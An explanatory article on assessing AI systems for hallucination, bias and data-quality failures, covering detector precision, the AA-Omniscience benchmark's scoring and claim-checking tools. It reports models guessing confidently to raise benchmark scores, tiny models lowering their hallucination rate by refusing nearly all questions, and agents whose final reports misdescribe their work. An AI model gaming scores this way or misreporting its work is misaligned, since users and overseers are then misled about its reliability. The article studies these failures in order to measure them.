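# How AI assessments detect hallucinated outputs, model bias and data-quality failures, and how reliable the detection is

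## The three failures and how an assessment looks for them

An AI assessment is a structured examination of whether an artificial intelligence system works well enough for its intended use, and whether it could harm the people who rely on it or whom it judges. Three common faults that assessors look for are hallucination, bias and data-quality failure. A system hallucinates when it produces fluent statements that are false or unsupported. It is biased when it treats groups of people differently without good reason. A data-quality failure occurs when the data that the system or its tests rely on are wrong, incomplete or out of date. Faults in data often cause hallucination and bias, and can also hide them from a test.

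Hallucination is mainly a problem of large language models, which learn from large amounts of text and write by predicting one piece of text at a time. Bias and poor data also affect simpler systems that score, rank or recognise people.

### Hallucination

A hallucination is fluent model output that is false or unsupported by the source it should have followed. *Large Language Models Hallucination*, a research survey (Alansari and Luqman, 2025), gives nearly the same definition and adds that the errors of early language models were often nonsense, which readers noticed at once. Current models write well whether or not they are right, so readers can't identify errors from the style.

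The definition contains two standards. One is factuality, which means agreement with real-world facts. Court News Ohio's *Attorney Suspended for Fake AI Cases, Other Ethics Violations* (2026) describes an AI output that failed this standard. A Cleveland lawyer used AI to draft a brief that cited four court cases that do not exist. The federal court could not find them with standard legal research tools. When asked for copies, she sent 1,395 pages of case law that did not include the four cases. The Supreme Court of Ohio suspended her indefinitely in November 2026 for this and other violations.

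Faithfulness is agreement with a given source document. AI scribes, which record a medical consultation and write the note, must meet this standard. Before approving such products, Ontario's purchasing agency gave every vendor the same two simulated recordings and had medical professionals judge the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) reports that 9 of the 20 approved systems fabricated content. Some notes contained statements such as "no masses found", although nobody in the recordings had discussed masses. Such a note would be unfaithful even if the statement were true of a real patient.

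An output can therefore have one quality without the other. In an example from Alansari and Luqman, a model correctly names the author of *Pride and Prejudice* and adds that she completed the manuscript in 1797. The addition may be accurate, but the reference text does not contain it. Conversely, a faithful summary of a mistaken article repeats the mistake. *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries* (Petrova, 2026) reports that one in nine claims in those summaries lacks support in its cited source. This figure measures faithfulness, so it does not mean that one claim in nine is false.

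Researchers do not agree on what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces the term from machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text, through summarisation to its present use for any factual error. In the paper's example, a model is given a passage stating that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street and is asked where he lives. It replies that he is fictional and has no real address. A researcher who works on summarisation might call this a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while one who works on general question answering might not, because it is true.

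Other researchers define hallucination differently. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, do not count a false answer as a hallucination if it agrees with the model's training data, since the model has reproduced what it learned. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, want to restrict the word to confident errors and exclude "I don't know" answers. They audited 91 papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 agreed that hallucination and expressed uncertainty should be kept separate, but only 4 said their own work had done so.

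*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a study of how researchers test hallucination detectors, concludes that scores from different tests are directly comparable only when the tests use, among other things, the same definition of hallucination, the same unit of measurement and a similar mix of cases. The unit alone can change the result a great deal. If every answer in a test contains ten claims, one of them false, the hallucination rate is 100% by answer and 10% by claim.

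### Bias

The word "bias" also has meanings unrelated to unfairness. Emory and Grossman (2026) point out in *A Primer on the Different Meanings of AI ‘Bias’ for Legal Practice* that autocorrect works only because it is biased towards common words and standard spellings. Assessors are concerned with bias against people and can test for it in three senses.

One form of model bias is unequal outcomes or error rates. A lender's system may approve a smaller share of applicants from one group, or a face-recognition system may reject genuine users from that group more often. A parity test compares these rates between groups. The nearest legal idea is disparate impact, which Emory and Grossman describe as the discriminatory effect of a practice that is neutral on its face.

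Bias can also mean different treatment of people who are otherwise identical. To detect it, an assessor runs a perturbation test, changing one attribute of an input, such as the name on a CV, to see whether the output changes. The test can show that the attribute affected the output, but not whether anyone intended the difference. The legal term "disparate treatment", by contrast, refers to intentional disadvantage.

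The remaining sense of bias is stereotyped content, which need not involve a decision about anyone. A model that makes every nurse in its stories a woman and every engineer a man repeats stereotypes to its readers. Assessors usually look for this with standard sets of questions.

### Data-quality failure

Five faults in data matter most to an assessment. The simplest is a wrong label, an incorrect answer recorded for an example. Emory and Grossman describe lawyers sorting documents for disclosure in a lawsuit. Junior and contract lawyers given batches with almost nothing relevant tend to mark some documents as relevant anyway, because finding nothing feels like failing at the job. A system trained on those labels learns to mark irrelevant documents as relevant.

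Leaked test items, or contamination, are test questions or answers that appear in a model's training data, so a good score may reflect memory. Poor coverage means the data omit, or barely include, some of the people or situations the system will meet. The Auditor General of Ontario notes, for example, that the vendor of the province's face-recognition service for online identity checks called its test group of 214 people "too small" in its own report. Unknown origin means nobody can establish where the data came from, which makes every other fault harder to check. The last fault, drift, is a change over time in the data a system receives, compared with the data used to build or test it. For instance, a shop's sales forecasts may go wrong as its customers grow older.

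Emory and Grossman observe that scattered mistakes in a large body of training data tend to cancel out, and that trouble usually comes from errors that skew in the same direction. Scattered mistakes matter more in test data, because each wrong answer in the key can cause a correct response to be marked as a failure.

A hiring tool at Amazon shows how bad data can lead to outputs that are both biased and false. Citing five people familiar with the project, Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that from 2014 a team built models to score job applicants from one to five stars. The models learned from CVs the company received over ten years, most of them from men. They marked down CVs containing the word "women's", as in captain of a women's chess club, and favoured verbs more common on male engineers' CVs, such as "executed" and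 "captured". Amazon corrected for those particular terms, but this did not guarantee that the models would not use others in the same way.

Because of problems in the underlying data, the tool also often recommended unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and its results were close to random. Amazon had disbanded the team by early 2017. The company said that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at its recommendations. A perturbation test that deleted the word "women's" would have exposed the penalty for that word but missed the preference for certain verbs, which a comparison of men's and women's scores might have revealed.

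### Kinds of assessment

"Assessment" covers several activities, which differ in who carries them out and in how much of the system that person can see.

| Kind | What it involves | Who usually does it | Usual access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark test | Running a set of questions or cases through the system and scoring the outputs | Developer, buyer or outside researchers | Inputs and outputs; developers can also see inside the model |
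| Audit | Examining a system, and often the organisation behind it, against stated criteria | Someone independent of the team responsible | Records, staff and earlier test results; sometimes the system itself |
| Impact assessment | Working out in advance whom a system could harm, and how | The organisation that plans to use it | Design documents and plans for use |
| Conformity assessment | Checking a system against the requirements of a law or standard, usually before sale | The maker or an accredited outside body | Technical documents and test results; sometimes the system itself |
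| Monitoring | Following outputs, complaints and incoming data after release | The operator, sometimes with the supplier | Live inputs and outputs, seldom with known correct answers |

An assessor's access to the model limits which methods they can use. Belikova and Rykov divide hallucination detectors into black-box methods, which need only the model's input and output text, and white-box methods, which also need its probabilities or internal activity. An outside assessor of a commercial model can often use only black-box methods. Organisations without their own methods can use published test guides such as Singapore's Starter Kit, which covers applications built on language models.

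The Ontario scribes went through several of these activities, which gave evaluators different levels of access. The purchasing agency's test used only two recordings. Vendors ran the recordings through their scribes out of the evaluators' sight, so the agency could not rule out repeated attempts, although vendors signed a statement that they had not edited the notes. The agency asked vendors to describe their controls for bias but did not require test results. Five of the 20 approved vendors had not submitted the required privacy and security-threat assessments. The Auditor General of Ontario discovered all this afterwards, largely from the agency's own records. Such an audit can show that a test was weak, but it does not provide the results that a proper test would have produced.

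### Measuring a detector

A detector is any procedure that scores or flags outputs as likely to be hallucinated. It may be a program, a second language model or a person with a checklist. To find out how good a detector is, an assessor needs ground truth, which is the answer or label that counts as correct for scoring. Ground truth can come from official records, a source document or human judgement, and it can be wrong. Bang and colleagues generated questions and answers automatically from Wikipedia and found that 2.8% of the answers in the subset they checked were incorrect.

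Four quantities describe the detector's performance. Sensitivity is the share of real failures that the detector flags. Specificity is the share of sound outputs that it leaves unflagged. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are real failures. The base rate is how common the failure is among the outputs tested, and it affects precision more than most people expect.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, 50 of them fabricated, and a detector has 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity. The detector flags 45 of the 50 fabrications. It also flags 10% of the 950 sound answers, producing 95 false alarms.

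| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Sound | 95 | 855 | 950 |
| Total | 140 | 860 | 1,000 |

Only 45 of the 140 flags are right, a precision of 32%, so a flag alone doesn't prove that an answer is fabricated. The detector is still useful for screening, because a reviewer who reads the 140 flagged answers instead of all 1,000 will see nine-tenths of the fabrications. Of the unflagged answers, 0.6% are fabricated, compared with 5% of all answers.

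The general formula, which Huang, Wan and Ou (2026), in *Prevalence Determines Precision*, set out in slightly different notation, is:

precision = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [(base rate × sensitivity) + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

With the figures above, precision is 0.045 ÷ (0.045 + 0.095), or 32%. The same detector would have a precision of 90% if half of the answers were fabricated, but only about 8% if 1% were. Raising specificity helps most when failures are rare. At the original base rate of 5%, a specificity of 99% would raise precision to about 83%.

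Huang and colleagues measured the effect on real financial data. Their detector searched share-index futures prices for the jumps that follow economic announcements, and they used official calendars to check which detections were genuine. They ran it on three sets of dates. Real announcements made up 100%, 82% and about 10% of the candidates, and the detector's precision was 100%, 91% and 18% respectively. Someone who had checked the detector only on the first two sets would have expected about 95% on the third. The formula predicted 17.7%, close to the actual 18%, but it needed the sensitivity measured on that set. The detector found 90% of the real events in the first set and only about two-thirds in the third, by their counts, so sensitivity may also need to be measured again in a new setting.

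Detectors of AI errors and AI-made content also have low precision, the share of flags that are correct, when what they look for is rare. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) compared a combination of several detectors for AI-generated images with a single detector. It calculated that if 1% of images were synthetic, the combination would have a precision of 13% and the single detector 57%, because the combination raised false alarms more than nine times as often. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for tools that look for fabricated references in scientific papers, puts the precision of the language model GPT-5.1 at 4% when 2% of references are fabricated, which means about 24 of every 25 flags are false alarms.

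Many detectors produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the assessor chooses the threshold above which an output is flagged. A lower threshold raises sensitivity and lowers specificity. To compare detectors without fixing a threshold, researchers use the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It equals the chance that the detector scores a random failure above a random sound output, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1.0 is perfect. If two fabricated answers score 0.8 and 0.4, and two sound ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the fabricated answer scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, and the AUROC is 0.75. The AUROC doesn't depend on the base rate, so a detector can keep the same AUROC while its precision drops from 90% when half the answers are fabricated to 32% when one in twenty is.

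## Measuring how often a model answers wrongly instead of admitting ignorance

An assessor can estimate how often a model hallucinates by asking it questions whose answers are known. In a closed-book benchmark, the model has no documents or search tool, so it must answer from what it learned in training or abstain by saying that it does not know. The test measures only factuality, since the model has no source document to be faithful to.

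The testing company Artificial Analysis launched one such benchmark, AA-Omniscience, in November 2025. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, health, law, software engineering, science and the humanities (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025).

### From question to score

The first step is to write questions that have one checkable answer. Jackson and colleagues used an automated agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5, to draw facts from authoritative sources and turn them into questions that only an expert could answer and that had short, exact answers, such as a date, name or number. The agent also revised its drafts. "Which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law?" has several right answers, so the agent narrowed it to a Privy Council case decided in 2020. It discarded a question about the date when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because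 it tested knowledge of a particular document rather than of programming. The team tried the questions on models from many laboratories to make sure the final set was hard.

The model is then told the topic and asked for only the answer. It is also told that admitting ignorance is better than answering wrongly. Ordinary users seldom say this, so a model may guess more often in normal use than in the test.

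One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million British thermal units per short ton, to one decimal place. A second language model then compares each answer with the reference answer and gives one of four grades.

| Grade | Example answer |
|---|---|
| Correct | 24.8 |
| Partially correct | 25 |
| Incorrect | 28.0 |
| Not attempted | The model says it is not certain without checking a source |

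The boundaries between grades are partly a matter of convention. Under the grader's instructions, if a model says it does not know who devised a thought experiment but that it could have been either of two philosophers, the answer is graded "not attempted" even though one of the two is right. An answer of "100.2 million" is correct when the reference is 100 million, but "28.1 million" is only partially correct when the reference is 28. Model graders also make clear mistakes, which affect every benchmark that relies on them. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human graders more closely than three other models did.

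The last step is to turn the four counts into scores:

accuracy = correct ÷ all questions

hallucination rate = incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partially correct + not attempted)

net score = 100 × (correct − incorrect) ÷ all questions

The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions that the model did not get right, which also include abstentions and partial answers. Lucky guesses count as correct, so the rate leaves them out. The net score runs from −100 to 100, and a model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0.

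### Which number matters to whom

Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 questions and give no partially correct answers. Model A gets 790 right and 105 wrong, and abstains on the other 105. Model B gets 200 right and 80 wrong, and abstains on the other 720.

| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 79% | 20% |
| Hallucination rate | 105 ÷ 210 = 50% | 80 ÷ 800 = 10% |
| Net score | 68.5 | 12 |
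| Wrong answers, as a share of all questions | 10.5% | 8% |
| Wrong answers, as a share of questions attempted | 105 ÷ 895 = 11.7% | 80 ÷ 280 = 28.6% |

Model A's hallucination rate is five times model B's, but the two give nearly the same number of wrong answers. When model B answers, it is more than twice as likely as model A to be wrong.

The last row is the relevant figure for someone who acts on answers without checking them, such as a student revising for an exam. It is also the base rate for a hallucination detector screening the model's answers. For an organisation that is liable for every error and asks the model a fixed number of questions, the relevant figure is wrong answers as a share of all questions, on which model B is slightly better.

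The hallucination rate matters most to a company whose system passes unanswered questions to a search tool or a human expert, because it shows how reliably the model hands over questions it cannot answer. Jackson and colleagues suggest that models with low accuracy and a low hallucination rate may suit such systems. The company would still pay for the handovers, and model B would hand over 72% of its questions.

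The net score suits a user for whom a wrong answer does as much harm as a right answer does good, but many users would put the harm higher. If a wrong answer does *k* times as much harm as a right answer does good, model A scores 790 − 105*k* and model B scores 200 − 80*k*. Model B overtakes model A only when *k* exceeds about 24. By then both scores are far below zero, and the user would do better without either model. So in this example, model B is never the best choice for someone who simply wants answers, despite its much lower hallucination rate.

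### Results in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the question set in October 2026. Version 1.1 has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking*. The company removed the 600 questions it had published and those that had become too easy, corrected ambiguous or faulty ones, and added new ones. It also changed the grader to GPT-5.6 Luna. It warns against comparing scores directly between the two versions, although Artificial Analysis (2026) found that models scored only 2 points lower on average. The scored questions are private, and models do almost equally well on a new public sample.

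Artificial Analysis' leaderboard, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, ranks Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 first on both accuracy and net score. The figures for the other three models below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). "Effort" is a setting that controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Numbers marked "about" are calculated from the published ones.

| Model and effort | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Net score | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
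|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, maximum | 79% | about 57% | 67 | about 12% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, high | 58% | 11% | 54 | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | about 65% | 50% | 48 | about 17% |
| Gemini 4 Argon, high | 48% | 4% | 46 | about 2% |

Of the questions Fable 5.2 doesn't get right, it answers between 51% and 63% wrongly instead of admitting ignorance. This hallucination rate is a range because the published figures are rounded. Fable 5.2 still has the best net score because it fails to get the right answer on so few questions. Google's Argon almost never gives a wrong answer, but it answers only about half of the questions correctly.

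Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra has a hallucination rate of 59% at maximum effort and that its accuracy is second only to Fable 5.2's. The rate for its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, was 50%. A model's hallucination rate can rise even if it gives no more wrong answers than before. For example, a model with 500 right answers, 250 wrong ones and 250 abstentions has a rate of 50%, because it answered wrongly on 250 of the 500 questions it did not get right. If a new version learns the answers to 200 of the questions on which the old one abstained and changes in no other way, its rate rises to 83% (250 of 300), although it makes the same mistakes.

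The rate can also vary with the effort setting alone. Gemini 4 Carbon's rate is 11% at high effort and 4% at medium effort, so a reported rate means little without the effort setting.

Scores have improved a great deal since the launch. Only three of the 36 models in the original test had a net score above zero, and the best, Claude 4.1 Opus, scored 4.8. GPT-5 at high effort got 39% of the questions right and had a hallucination rate of 81%, so it answered about half of all the questions wrongly. Artificial Analysis (2026) later recorded a fall in hallucination rate from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra, with no loss of accuracy.

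A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of what GPT-6.2 Astra writes is false. The questions are deliberately hard, and the model has to answer them without the search tools that many products provide. All the questions are in English, and many of the sources come from English-speaking countries. Results also vary by field. At launch, Claude 4.1 Opus did best in law, GPT-5.1 in business and xAI's Grok 4 in health, so a hospital that chose a model by its overall score might not have picked the one that did best in health.

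### Models that refuse nearly everything

LFM3-1.7B, a tiny model, has the third-lowest hallucination rate on the leaderboard, at 8%. On an earlier version of the page, Artificial Analysis listed another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, as having the lowest rate, at 1%.

These models are unlikely to be able to answer many questions correctly. Jackson and colleagues found that accuracy rises with a model's size, but hallucination rates do not consistently fall. If a model can answer hardly any questions correctly, nearly every question counts in the denominator of its hallucination rate, so it can reach 1% only by declining to answer almost all of them. A model with 10 right answers, 10 wrong ones and 980 abstentions would have a rate of 10 ÷ 990, or 1%, even though half of the answers it gave were wrong.

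A model that refuses every question gets a net score of 0, which is a fairer result, but 0 was at first a fairly good score. Jackson and colleagues point out that such a model would have come fourth of the 36 they tested, though the highest refusal rate was 58%. A score of 0 no longer looks respectable now that the leading models score above 60.

The company's overall ranking of models, the Intelligence Index, has a milder form of the same problem. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. A model that answered no questions would get all 5 points for not hallucinating. Of the 15 points available, model A from the example above would get 10.4 and model B would get 6.5.

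### Why models guess

AA-Omniscience does not penalize abstaining, but most tests treat it as a failure. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this scoring is a main reason why models still make things up. In their account, errors first arise when a model learns from large amounts of text, because some facts, such as the birthday of a little-known person, appear too rarely for it to learn them. Later training could teach the model to abstain on such questions, but developers want high scores on well-known benchmarks, most of which give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an abstention.

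The argument rests on a short calculation. Let *p* be the chance that the model's best guess is right. With no penalty for errors, guessing earns *p* points on average and abstaining earns 0, so guessing pays however small *p* is. If a wrong answer costs *k* points, guessing earns

*p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

on average, which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *k* ÷ (1 + *k*). AA-Omniscience sets *k* at 1, so a guess pays only if it is more likely right than wrong. A model that is 30% sure expects to gain 0.3 points by guessing on an ordinary test and to lose 0.4 on this one.

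Kalai and colleagues propose that each test question should state the confidence required to answer, with the penalty for a wrong answer set to match. A 75% threshold would carry a penalty of 3 points, and a 90% threshold a penalty of 9. AA-Omniscience penalises errors but doesn't tell the model how heavily. A model that is 60% sure and abstains follows the instruction to prefer abstaining to answering wrongly, but misses an average gain of 0.2 points.

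Scoring rules may push every developer towards guessing, but other training choices evidently matter a great deal, because developers who compete on much the same benchmarks have produced very different models. When AA-Omniscience launched, the hallucination rate was 26% for Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Haiku and 81% for GPT-5 at high effort.

Penalties can also reward a model for refusing too much. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version might deduct half a point for an error instead of a whole one. A model could then raise its expected score by guessing whenever it was more than one-third sure, and a model that answered everything and got half of it right would score 25 instead of 0. No single penalty suits every task. Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), also argues against rewarding guesses about facts but accepts that attempts that might fail are useful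 in other work, such as writing new software features, where the user can test the result.

Developers can now raise a model's score by reducing its errors. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) attributes that model's rise in the Intelligence Index partly to fewer hallucinations. This is consistent with scoring rules shaping behaviour, but it doesn't establish that Google trained the model with the index in mind.

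### Why rates from different benchmarks do not compare

Other factuality benchmarks use different questions and scoring. OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) also uses short questions with one right answer, but it has no grade for partially correct answers, so the answer "25" in the coal example would have to go into another category. Its summary figures include the share of attempted questions that the model got right. Google DeepMind's FACTS Benchmark Suite (2025) has four parts, only one of which is a closed-book test. In the others, the model has to use a search engine, answer questions about images or base its answer on a long document. The headline FACTS score is the average accuracy over the four parts, so it mixes factuality with faithfulness, and a wrong answer lowers it no more than an abstention does.

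Two figures called "hallucination rate" may measure different things. HalluLens, the benchmark by Bang and colleagues, divides wrong answers by the number of questions the model attempted, which gives model A a rate of 11.7% and model B a rate of 28.6%. AA-Omniscience gives them 50% and 10% for the same answers, so the two benchmarks rank the models in opposite order.

Converting the figures to a common formula would not be enough to make them comparable. A model that abstains when told to may guess when the instructions do not mention abstaining, and questions chosen because current models fail on them will produce more errors than questions drawn at random. Two models' rates are comparable when both models have answered the same questions under the same instructions and the same grader has marked the answers.

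## Checking an output's claims against sources and records

Closed-book benchmark questions have short answers that a grader can mark right or wrong. A biography, summary or research report can mix true and false statements, so a single grade for the whole text is not very informative. Claim checking splits the text into separate statements and compares each with evidence, which can be the web, a document supplied to the model or, when a system carries out tasks, the record of its actions.

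### From an answer to a score

A claim checker is usually a language model that works in five steps. It splits the answer into single claims, rewrites each to make sense on its own, and searches for evidence. It then decides whether the evidence supports each claim, contradicts it or is insufficient, and combines the verdicts into a score. The annotators in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (2026) used these three verdicts and counted ambiguous evidence as insufficient.

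Suppose someone asks a model about Calder Observatory, an invented example, and gets this answer:

> Calder Observatory opened in 1931. Edith Crane founded it with her sister Ruth, and she discovered a comet there in 1934. Its telescope was the largest in the country until 1950. The observatory closed in 1972, and the building is now a school.

The four sentences contain six claims. Only the opening date is wrong. Building work began in 1931, but the observatory opened in 1932. The correct score is five out of six, or 83%. The table shows how a checker could get a different score.

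| Claim | True? | What goes wrong | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observatory opened in 1931 | No | Decision: a local history mentions building work in 1931, and the checker treats the matching year as support | Supported |
| Edith Crane founded it with her sister Ruth | Yes | Nothing | Supported |
| Edith Crane discovered a comet there in 1934 | Yes | Rewriting: the checker takes "she" to mean Ruth | Contradicted |
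| Its telescope was the largest in the country until 1950 | Yes | Splitting: the checker drops "until 1950", so the claim appears to be about today | Contradicted |
| The observatory closed in 1972 | Yes | Nothing | Supported |
| The building is now a school | Yes | Retrieval: the search finds only pages about the observatory's early years | Insufficient evidence |

The checker marks three of the six claims as supported, a score of 50%. An assessor who then reports that half of the answer is false makes a further error, because one of the verdicts means only that the search found nothing useful. Leaving that claim out would give three out of five, or 60%. Both scores are far too low, and the checker has passed the one false claim.

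Splitting and rewriting go wrong less often than this example suggests. In *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers examined 410 claims that a language model had extracted from 15 answers about people, science and geography. One claim misstated the original answer, and 13 (3.2%) made sense only with the surrounding text. More complex writing may be harder to split. People also do not always agree on what a good split is. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026), three annotators judged extracted claims on five qualities, and all three agreed in 74% to 93% of cases, depending on the quality.

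### Factual precision

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, introduced the score that most later work builds on:

factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's FActScore is an average over the answers in which the model does not abstain. It differs from the precision of a detector's flags.

Min and colleagues asked three systems for biographies of 183 people and paid freelancers to check each claim against Wikipedia. On average, Wikipedia supported 58.3% of the claims in a ChatGPT biography and 71.5% of those in a biography from PerplexityAI, which could search the web.

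The formula ignores omissions, so a scientist's biography isn't penalized for leaving out her Nobel Prize. A model can also raise its score by making fewer claims. An answer with eight supported claims out of ten scores 80%, but it would score 100% if the model kept only the two safest claims. All three systems in the study made more errors towards the end of their biographies, so stopping early would have improved their scores. Adding ten trivial but true claims to the 80% answer would also raise its score, to 90%.

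To detect omissions, an assessor needs a list of the claims that a good answer should contain. Recall is the share of those claims that appear in the answer. Unless the assessor weights claims by importance, both measures count a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong publication date.

An unsupported claim is not necessarily false. Min and colleagues examined 30 of PerplexityAI's unsupported claims and found that a sentence in Wikipedia directly contradicted only 13 of them. In seven cases, the problem was clear only from reading the whole page, often because the page left out something it should have mentioned if it were true. Five claims were subjective, and in three cases the freelancers had made a mistake. The other two cases were an irrelevant statement and an error in Wikipedia.

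Checking by hand cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automated checker, whose overall score for a model differed from the human one by less than 2%. The checker could still be unreliable on any particular claim, because false claims that it accepts and true claims that it rejects cancel out in the overall score.

### SAFE and its successors

FActScore works best on subjects that Wikipedia covers. SAFE (Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator), which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2024, uses Google Search instead. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. For each claim, a language model writes a search query, reads the results and uses them to write the next query. After five searches, it decides whether the results support the claim. The model sees only short snippets of each web page, so it may reject a true claim because the evidence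 is in a table or footnote, or accept a false one because a snippet is ambiguous.

This weakness shows up in checks of research reports. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) tested several checkers on 621 claims from 15 AI-written reports. Their own checker, DeepFact-Eval, summarises whole documents, asks follow-up questions about details missing from the summaries, and searches again if the evidence is still insufficient. They also adapted GPT-Researcher, a general research agent, for checking. All three checkers below used the same language model, GPT-4.1. The sensitivities are calculated from the published accuracy, precision and recall.

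| Checker | Accuracy | Unsupported claims flagged (sensitivity) | Supported claims passed (specificity) | Cost per claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 55.9% | about 80% | 41% | Negligible |
| GPT-Researcher | 69.1% | about 22% | 99% | $0.18 |
| DeepFact-Eval | 83.4% | about 75% | 88% | $1.16 |

SAFE flags more than half of the supported claims, because it tends to treat a failed search as a lack of support. GPT-Researcher has the opposite fault and accepts sources as support when they are only on the same topic. DeepFact-Eval avoids both extremes, and its accuracy rises to 87.2% with the newer GPT-5.

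These figures depend on ground truth that was hard to establish. The researchers recruited specialists with doctoral-level knowledge and hid claims with known answers among those they had to check. Working alone, the specialists judged only 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly. They then reviewed the verdicts of three AI checkers in turn, changing their own labels when a checker offered better evidence, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Two of the three checkers were versions of DeepFact-Eval, so the final labels may favour its method. Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that repeated revision can tune a benchmark to the checkers used to revise it.

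DeepFact-Eval also did well on two older benchmarks, where it agreed with the recorded labels 84.6% and 82.0% of the time. After the researchers re-examined the disagreements, they raised its estimated accuracy to 94.7% and 93.0%. But because they re-examined only disagreements, they could not find cases where the checker and the label were both wrong.

A checker can have high accuracy and still miss most unsupported claims. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) describes a checker that judges simple sentences whole and breaks up only the complex ones. One trial version judged about 79% of sentences correctly but flagged only 16% of the unsupported ones. Roughly a fifth of the sentences were unsupported, so accepting every sentence would have been slightly more accurate. Doubling the number of search results reduced the share of unsupported sentences flagged to 11%. A new search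 aimed at the doubtful parts of a sentence raised it to 52%, while accuracy rose by less than three percentage points.

Newer checkers are not always better at separating supported from unsupported text. Wang and colleagues compared three of them on 2,468 sentences that all three covered. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 74% for both ElementCheck and VeriScore, a 2024 successor to SAFE, and 65% for FastFact, from 2025. ElementCheck was better than VeriScore at telling contradicted sentences from those without enough evidence. Recent designs have reduced the work needed. SAFE made about 94 searches per answer in these tests and ElementCheck made 21, while *VeriFastScore* (2025) combines splitting and checking in a single call to a language model.

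### When the source is supplied

If a model has to work from a given source, such as an article it is summarising, the checker compares its claims with that source and measures faithfulness instead of factuality. Many assistants use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a search component finds documents and a language model writes an answer from them. A wrong answer can come from either part. *Testing the Performance of an LLM-based Search Assistant Application*, by the testing company Resaro, describes how to find out which part is at fault. Resaro tested an assistant on the Singapore Airlines website that answers travel questions from the airline's own documents. The test set had 2,800 questions, some with misspellings or synonyms to imitate real users.

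A language model split the assistant's answers and the reference answers into claims and compared them in both directions, which gave factual precision and recall. Resaro also measured whether the assistant had retrieved the right documents and whether those documents supported the claims in its answer. The combination of results locates the fault. Suppose an airline's limit for cabin bags is 7 kg:

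| Retrieved document | Assistant's answer | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Current rules, 7 kg | 10 kg | Generation failure: the model departed from a correct source |
| Old rules, 10 kg | 10 kg | Retrieval failure: the model faithfully repeated an outdated source |
| Nothing about bags | 10 kg | Both: the search failed, and the model invented an answer instead of abstaining |
| Nothing about bags | 7 kg | Both, hidden by a correct answer from memory or luck |

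A test that checks only final answers would pass the last case, although the assistant may answer incorrectly when the limit changes. The diagnosis matters because a better language model will not fix a search component that finds the wrong document. Resaro published its method but not the assistant's scores.

Retrieval does not guarantee faithful answers. *Legal RAG Hallucinations* reports that a Westlaw research tool cited a nonexistent paragraph of the US bankruptcy rules.

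Fan and colleagues measured how well automated checkers judge whether a cited source supports a claim. Two postgraduate students labelled just over 120 claims from ten answers to research questions, and the researchers compared the checkers' judgements with the labels the students settled on.

| Comparison | Agreement on whether the source supports the claim |
|---|---|
| One student with the other | 92.5% |
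| HALLUHARD checker with the students | 87.9% |
| OpenAI model with web search, with the students | 84.9% |
| SAFE with the students | 81.8% |

The HALLUHARD checker opens full web pages and PDFs instead of relying on snippets. Its lead over SAFE is only about seven claims, so a larger sample might change the ranking. All three checkers agreed with the students at least 94% of the time on the easier question of whether the cited work existed and had the right details.

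Models also misrepresent sources more often than they invent them. In the same study, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search gave a faulty reference for 7% of its claims about research, but in about 30% of cases the source did not support the claim. In one example, a model cited a real paper about the SimpleQA benchmark and wrote that the benchmark's questions cover time-sensitive knowledge, but the paper requires answers that do not change over time.

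Checking a report against its own citations misses claims without a citation, as *DeepResearchEval* (2026) points out, and cannot establish that the cited source is right. According to *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), no current benchmark covers the whole chain from the claim to the citation, the cited passage and the reliability of the source.

### Agents, their files and their logs

An agent is a system that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a search engine or a command line. Its final report may misdescribe the files it received or the work it did, so an assessor needs both the files and a record of its actions.

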